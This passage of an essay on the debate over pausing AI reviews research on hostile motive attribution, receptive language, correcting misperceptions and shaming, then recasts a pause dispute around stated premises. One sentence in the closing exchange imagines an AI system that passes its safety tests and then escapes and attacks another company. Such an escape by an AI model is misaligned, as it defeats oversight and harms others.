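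A sense of threat may make the bias worse. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* found that people who felt more threatened by the other side also rated its motives more negatively, while their view of their own side's motives did not change. Both camps in the pause debate feel severely threatened, one by extinction and the other by Chinese domination.

Hostile motives are sometimes real, though. *“Ingroup love” and “outgroup hate” in intergroup conflict between natural groups* reports on football fans and political party supporters who were given money that they could keep, use to help their own group, or use to hurt another. Hatred of the other group did influence their choices, depending on how bitter the rivalry was and whether the conflict was about morality.

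The evidence on tone comes mainly from research on *receptiveness*, the use of language that shows a willingness to engage with the other view. In *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans, Minson and colleagues built an algorithm to measure it in text. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. According to Braver Angels' *The Right Way to Talk across Divides*, the researchers compared discussions that contained an attack with attack-free discussions of the same article, of similar length and date. That comparison can't rule out that receptive editors were attacked less because their disagreements were milder.

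Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers taught some people to write receptively, for example by hedging their claims, acknowledging the other view and pointing out areas of agreement. A control group wrote in their natural style. Readers who disagreed with the writers found the trained ones more persuasive, thought they had better judgement and were keener to talk to them again.

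Francesca Gino, one of five co-authors on the 2020 paper, later lost her tenured post at Harvard after the university found misconduct in other papers. She denies the misconduct. The main finding doesn't depend on that paper alone. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, by Yeomans, Minson and colleagues but not Gino, covers a set of studies with 17,184 participants in all. It found that when one person in a disagreement was receptive, the other tended to be too. Luo (2023) reported that people became 50 percent more willing to discuss Covid-19 vaccines after they had received the training and learned that the other person had too. The second condition matters because few people in the pause debate can assume that their opponents have had the training.

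Correcting false beliefs about the other side can have large effects. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, surveyed 4,741 people in four studies. Democrats and Republicans overestimated the other party's support for violence and willingness to use it by 245 to 442 percent. When the researchers told participants the true figures, participants' own support for violence fell by 34 percent in one experiment, and their willingness to use it fell by 44 percent in another. Part of the effect remained about a month later.

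Other research supports the same conclusion. According to *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict*, Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel became more opposed to violence after learning that the other group overwhelmingly opposed it. *Correcting misperceptions of gun policy support can foster intergroup cooperation* is the closest parallel to a policy dispute. Its two experiments corrected American gun owners' beliefs about how many gun owners favoured background checks and waiting periods, and measured whether this made them more willing to work with people who don't own guns.

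A correction can only remove the part of the perceived hostility that is mistaken. In the first survey in *Why partisans feel hated*, Democrats and Republicans each gave the other party an average rating of 18 or 19 out of 100. The dislike was real, but most people overestimated it, thinking the other party rated them even lower.

None of these experiments was about pausing AI, and a correction like Mernyk's would first require a survey of what each camp actually wants. Such a survey would be cheap, and the results might embarrass either side.

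People who listen to opponents may also lose standing with their own side. Stafford's *The costs of being open-minded* describes experiments in which Americans thought less of members of their own party who were willing to hear from the other. The effect appeared on subjects from climate change to the regulation of social media. But when the speaker from the other party was not typical of it, people thought better of the listener. A critic of pausing might therefore find it easier to be seen listening to a retired general who favours a treaty than to a protester outside OpenAI.

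### The case for being sharp

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, thinks campaigners have been too polite. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore told Shapira that a safety researcher who had joined Anthropic was a sellout, and that "you don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." Elmore argues that staff who own shares in these companies partly hope to win the race, and that outside researchers depend on the companies for access to their models. Elmore thinks courtesy towards them hides a fundamental disagreement about whether to stop first and solve the problems afterwards. Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI US, agrees with much of this but worries that Elmore is alienating allies for little benefit.

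Elmore also argues that protests supplied a missing mood. A campaign that sounded calm about extinction would have been hard to believe, and people could reasonably ask why nobody was in the street if AI was so dangerous. A small demonstration was enough to answer that question.

There is good evidence that shame can change behaviour. Before a primary election in Michigan in 2006, the political scientists Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter listing who in the neighbourhood had voted before and promising an updated list after the election. Turnout was 37.8 percent among people who received the letter and 29.7 percent among those who got no letter. But most people already agree that voting is a duty, whereas engineers who believe their work makes AI safer don't agree that they are doing anything shameful. An insult may only convince them that the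 campaigners are hostile. Shame is more likely to work on a company that has broken its own promise.

Some arguments about China are also made in bad faith, and treating them as sincere can waste years. If a company raises the Chinese threat whenever anyone proposes regulation, then lobbies to sell China advanced chips, the threat matters little to it. A commenter under Alexander's dialogue tested for this by asking whether opponents worried about China would support restoring the ban on chip exports. Several opponents said at once that they would. The question was pointed, but it let sincere opponents distinguish themselves from people using China as an excuse.

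Elmore's organisation, PauseAI US, now concentrates on helping voters talk to their representatives, and Elmore recently moved from San Francisco to Washington. Harsh words about Anthropic's staff may do the campaign little harm with voters, but they would do more if it later needed the company's engineers to explain to Congress how to inspect a data centre.

### The exchange again, with the premises stated

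In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten summary of the online pause debate, Alexander looked for the points on which participants really disagreed, as readers noted when they recommended it. His two characters could do the same with their own disagreement.

Suppose an opponent of a pause grants that a joint pause would be safer than a race if both countries kept it, but doubts that anyone would catch China breaking it in time. The opponent's main worry is a training run hidden among ordinary work in a data centre that inspectors already know about. The opponent would reconsider if American and Chinese engineers held a trial in which each team hid training runs for the other to find, and the inspectors caught nine out of ten within two months. Detection that fast would leave most of America's eight-month lead intact.

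The supporter accepts the test and admits that nobody has passed one. If inspectors kept failing, the supporter would stop promising that people could keep all their present AI services, because the only verifiable pause would then involve switching off data centres. The supporter also disputes the premise that losing the race would be worse than the danger a pause averts. The supporter puts the chance of losing control of advanced AI at 30 percent, and the opponent puts it at 5 percent. The supporter would lower that estimate if developers correctly predicted, several times in a row, how new models would behave before anyone trained them. The opponent would raise theirs if a system that had passed its developer's safety tests escaped and attacked another company.

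The opponent then asks what the supporter would want if China refused. The supporter replies that America should slow down only as far as its lead allows, and agrees to say so publicly. In return, the opponent agrees to support making China an offer, since a refusal would strengthen the case against a pause and the offer wouldn't bind anyone until China accepted. They still disagree about whether a pause is wise, but both now want their government to pay for the trial.
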